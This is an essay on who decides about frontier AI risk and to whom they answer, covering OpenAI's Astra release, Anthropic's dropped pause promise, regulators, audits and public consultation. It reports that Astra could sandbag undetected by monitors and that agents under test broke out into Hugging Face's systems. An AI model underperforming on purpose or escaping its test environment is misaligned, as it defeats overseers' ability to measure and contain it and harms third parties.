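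Private ownership also makes a voluntary pause harder. In 1974 most of the biologists worked at universities, and many depended on the same public funders, which could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and may lose them by pausing. Biogen's willingness to accept regulation is encouraging, but its rivals could not have used a bacterium to overtake it within a few months.

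The greatest difference between AI and these earlier technologies may be how much the experts disagree. Almost every physicist agreed about the collider, and they had the Moon as evidence. Experiments could test the main fear about recombinant DNA within a few years, and the experts largely came to agree. AI researchers have no comparable evidence from nature, and a test of today's model may reveal little about its successor. Häggström compares the 1946 report's call for further work with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released the model. In 1946, Konopinski and his colleagues could at least calculate how much heat the air would lose.

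## Who decides about AI risk now, and to whom they answer

In 2023 OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4 was safe enough to release. In September 2026 it did the same with GPT-6 Astra, which it had found could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. When critics say that a handful of people decide about AI risk for everyone, they mean decisions like these.

Dario Amodei doesn't dispute that few people make the decisions about AI risk. In a CBS interview that aired in November 2025, he said "no one" had elected him or Sam Altman, Rogelberg reports. (Townhall dates the interview a year later, apparently because the clip was circulating again.) The more serious charge is that AI companies don't have to answer to anyone. Unelected people can still be accountable; nobody elects British judges, for example, but a higher court can overturn their rulings.

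### What counts as answering to someone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the term "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to test. Under his definition, people are accountable if they must justify their conduct to a specific body, or forum, that can question and judge them, and if they may face consequences as a result. These conditions are usually shortened to information, debate and consequences.

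Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Bovens thinks it does, even if the forum never imposes any. A friend and an examiner may give a student the same comments on her essay, but only the examiner can fail her. The consequences needn't be legal, and can include a veto, a dismissal or ruinous publicity. Such publicity largely ended the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism.

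Bovens distinguishes accountability from publishing information and consulting people before a decision, which are often confused with it. No particular body has to examine published information, and people consulted beforehand can't demand a justification afterwards or do anything if they don't like it. These distinctions matter here because AI companies publish a great deal and have consulted thousands of people.

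His test was meant for officials who exercise public authority, and it shouldn't apply to every business. The case for applying it to frontier developers is that their decisions can badly hurt people who have never dealt with them, as the developers themselves say. OpenAI's rules cover "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

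### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal. Once a model reaches that level, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

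OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

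The Critical rating seems well founded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model, with experts running the assessment, found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. The definition of Critical was almost word for word the same as in April 2025, so OpenAI hadn't moved the threshold to suit the model. The rating is also more believable because it brought delays and restrictions. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, and a rating that makes the model look dangerous may help those sales.

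Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Further layers of protection should catch some of the rest, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber features. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and sets no numerical threshold. Somebody had to decide that these safeguards were sufficient, and therefore how much danger to accept, which is the decision Christiano and Dahl would least want to leave to engineers.

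Under the 2025 framework, that person is the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his designee appoints the group's members and chair, can accept or reject its advice, and can decide without it. Outside experts test a model when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. In August the company voluntarily promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra.

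The board of directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. The committee can demand reports, and when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that it could also halt a release. On paper, this arrangement meets all of Bovens's conditions.

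There are two reasons for doubt. First, OpenAI did not say in its release announcement whether the committee had reviewed Astra, so the public can't tell whether anyone asked hard questions. Second, when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees and investors revolted. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Later directors have stronger formal powers, but they may be reluctant to use them because they know what happened in 2023.

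OpenAI does much better on sharing information. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. A company that only wanted to look good would have left this out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's long technical report on the model, also includes a public log of corrections. On 9 September, the company expanded the limitations section to explain that not having observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable everywhere. The correction was honest, but it came six days after the release, too late for anyone outside the company to use it to argue for a delay.

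### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic removed that promise from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

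A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones will build the next generation of models and the world may be no safer. But if every company adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, because at most one can have a significant lead. In a close race, none would have to pause. Each company would also judge for itself how far ahead it was.

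OpenAI has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but it has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. These conditions are better than none, but the conduct of the least careful company can still lower the standard for a more careful one.

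Anthropic wrote the original promise, judged that it no longer made sense, and replaced it. Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares and can choose a majority of the company's directors, so they are more independent than an ordinary board. But outsiders had no way to hold the company to the promise, though many had treated it as made to them and some had cited it as evidence that companies could regulate themselves.

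Rost (2026) made much the same complaint in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* about an earlier revision of the policy, from May 2025. He wrote that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. People did object, but Anthropic didn't have to answer them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies across the industry, found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that most had no independent oversight of safety decisions.

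In September 2026, less than seven months after dropping the promise, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. The two positions are consistent, since both rest on the idea that one company can't usefully stop alone. But Anthropic can't enforce a shared pause on companies that don't want one, so someone else would have to.

### What outsiders can do

The table shows what several outside bodies can require of a frontier developer, and what can happen if they don't like the answer.

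| Check | Can it demand answers? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Yes, including a published safety policy and reports of serious incidents | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, including documents and access to test a model | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or an order to withdraw the model from the EU |
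| UK AI Security Institute | No, companies cooperate voluntarily | A published evaluation |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Only as far as companies keep their word | No legal penalty |
| US congressional committee | Yes, by subpoena | Bad publicity, and perhaps a new law |

Rost grades six arrangements for governing AI using Bovens's conditions. He rates accountability as "strong" in the American regulation of AI medical devices, where officials review the evidence before a device is sold and can order a recall. He rates it as "failing" for the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, where he argues that none of the three conditions works. Rost was the only grader and presents his results as hypotheses, but the contrast is hard to dispute. A company needs permission before it can sell software for reading X-rays, while OpenAI did not need the federal government's permission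 to release Astra.

His verdict is a little harsh on the whole system by late 2026, because some disclosure had become mandatory. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European code for general-purpose models. California also requires a large developer to follow the safety policy it has published and to publish its reasons when it materially changes that policy. But the developer still writes the policy, so it can leave out commitments it might break, and the law gives cautious lawyers some reason to recommend that.

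The $1 million fine is also small for OpenAI, which investors valued at an estimated $500 billion in February 2026, according to Rogelberg. It is equivalent to a $1 fine for a household worth $500,000. The publicity around a violation would probably cost the company more.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Rost rates the accountability of the EU's AI Act as "strained", partly because only three of the 27 member states had named both required national authorities by early 2025. The missing authorities matter less for the most capable models, because the Commission supervises their developers directly. But it doesn't license models before release, and it can withdraw them only from the European market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use a withdrawn model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

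The British institute that tests frontier models can't require companies to give it access to them. Rost points out that if a company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Ministers created the institute without legislation and have already changed its mandate, so a future minister who found its reports inconvenient could change it again.

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, and on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised them in an accord signed with Donald Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An audit can give outsiders better information because someone other than the company checks it. But an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, as Enron's investors learned in 2001. Much therefore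 depends on who picks the auditor, who reads the report, and whether a bad report can stop the company from going ahead.

Bovens allows that people can impose an obligation on themselves, as with voluntary audits, so being voluntary doesn't make the accord worthless. Its weakness is that a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that hopes for government contracts might hesitate to annoy him, but that would make it accountable to his personal reaction, which is a poor substitute for a court's judgment. Rost criticises a similar set of White House commitments from 2023 because officials and executives negotiated them without public deliberation or legislation.

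Legislative hearings are best at debate. A senator can force a reluctant executive to appear, ask follow-up questions, and produce documents that contradict the answers. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into how OpenAI's systems had broken into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York City Council heard from AI company witnesses in October. But a city council has little power over a frontier developer, and senators have to persuade many colleagues before a hearing changes anything. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models, but more than three years later Congress had not set up a licensing system.

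### Asking for comments

Governments also ask the public directly, though few people notice. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what happened when the United States, Colombia and Australia invited comments on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The United States received 326 comments, about one per million people, on whether developers should make powerful models freely available. Colombia received 73 on its national AI plan. Australia, which has the smallest population of the three, received 510.

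The low numbers aren't surprising given how the governments sought responses. American officials announced the consultation in speeches at Washington research institutes and in the Federal Register, which few people read outside of work, and posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond. It didn't attach the draft plan to the invitation, and one respondent complained that the plan was hard to find. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics, and only one came from someone classed simply as an individual.

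Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Officials told the researchers they had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but they hadn't marked any changes in the document. American officials said they had listened to people's concerns but didn't explain what difference this had made.

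Australia did better by holding a town hall with 345 participants and a series of round tables, then publishing a report on what people had said and what the government would do about it. One result was a temporary group of experts to advise on rules for AI. That was a good response if it is what people wanted, but it also shows that a public consultation can end with the question going back to specialists.

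The study's standard for responsiveness is debatable. A government may read a comment carefully and reject it for good reasons, and a few hundred volunteers shouldn't dictate policy to millions. But a government does owe commenters an explanation, and two of the three governments gave hardly any. Even a good explanation wouldn't be accountability in Bovens's sense, because people who dislike it have to wait for the next election.

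Aaronson and Moreno cite a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Whether the market protects bystanders

Townhall's answer to the question of who elected Amodei and Altman is that nobody did and nobody should have. It argues that the market disciplines developers because it "punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones", while government is supposed to deal with the side effects of their products. It says democracy is good at letting people consent to power and remove it, whereas an economy needs competence.

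Much of this is true for customers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Developers know that a bank can switch to a rival if its AI system leaks clients' details, and this threat works faster than most laws, without requiring an expert panel.

The people hurt by Astra, if anyone is, may not be customers. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $1 billion and bring its customers another $1 billion in benefits. There is also a 1% chance that criminals use it for an attack that costs hospitals, banks and households $500 billion. For everyone together, the average result is

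$2 billion − 1% × $500 billion = −$3 billion

so the company shouldn't release it. But the company doesn't bear most of that loss. Even if a court made it pay compensation, it couldn't pay more than it had. If it was worth $50 billion, its own average result would be

$1 billion − 1% × $50 billion = +$0.5 billion

and its shareholders would gain from the release. The figures are invented, and the largest AI companies are worth several times as much as this one. Their value would probably collapse after such a disaster, though, just when the victims needed the money.

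Customers may even push companies toward weaker safety checks. OpenAI warned Astra's users that the new checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to computer security. A programmer who loses an afternoon to a false alarm has a reason to prefer a model with fewer checks, since the checks protect other people, such as a hospital patient she will never meet. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting the checks to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It still added them, at what it calls significant computing cost. Fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity could explain that decision, as could a sincere wish not to hurt anyone, but customer demand explains it less well.

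Sales are also poor evidence of whether people wanted the technology. A hospital administrator might wish nobody had built a model that can break into her computers, but once one exists, she may have to buy an AI system to defend them. Her purchase would count as demand and, on Townhall's view, as a vote for AI.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of harm that the market couldn't have prevented. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said the safeguards on its released products would have stopped them. But the model involved was unreleased, so it had no customers who could have taken their money elsewhere, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

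Townhall's reply therefore depends heavily on its second claim, that developers also answer to government. CBS News reported in 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Townhall is right that voters don't need to choose products for oversight to improve. Legislators could require safety tests and insurance, and make companies liable for harm to third parties, while leaving everything else to competition. This would be a fairly conventional way to regulate a dangerous industry, but Congress had done considerably less by late 2026.

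### Whether to build it at all

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. That month a CBS interviewer asked him whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said he would accept some kind of oversight or joint governance by a combination of elected governments, because a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. This fear is reasonable, but someone must still decide which combination is the right one, and so far Amodei himself seems to be making that decision.

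Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, objected in November that a say in how people use AI comes too late. He compared the companies' consultations to market research, because the companies never asked whether anyone should build machines meant to replace human labour. Amodei had just insisted that he wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely asked him whether any country's public, in a citizens' assembly or a referendum, would choose to build such a technology or would allow AI systems to improve themselves. Amodei hadn't replied when Lovely published his questions.

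Lovely writes that no one voted for this, "nor would they if given the chance". Townhall similarly expects that a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing. Lovely concludes that companies must ask the public, while Townhall concludes that they must not. Both could be wrong about what people would say. The Cambridge board and the Snohomish assembly both accepted the technology under rules. They faced smaller questions than superintelligence, but their decisions are a reason not to assume that the public would simply refuse.

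Blaming Amodei alone for the lack of a public vote would be unfair, because no company can hold a referendum. But a company can decline to build something until a legislature has considered it, and none of the leading developers has done so. Each can say that the others would go ahead anyway, which is the reasoning Anthropic relied on when it dropped its promise to pause.

Elected representatives could take up the question themselves. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Common Dreams reports. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. In late November, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to act. Trump has rejected new limits on AI, and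 if he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.
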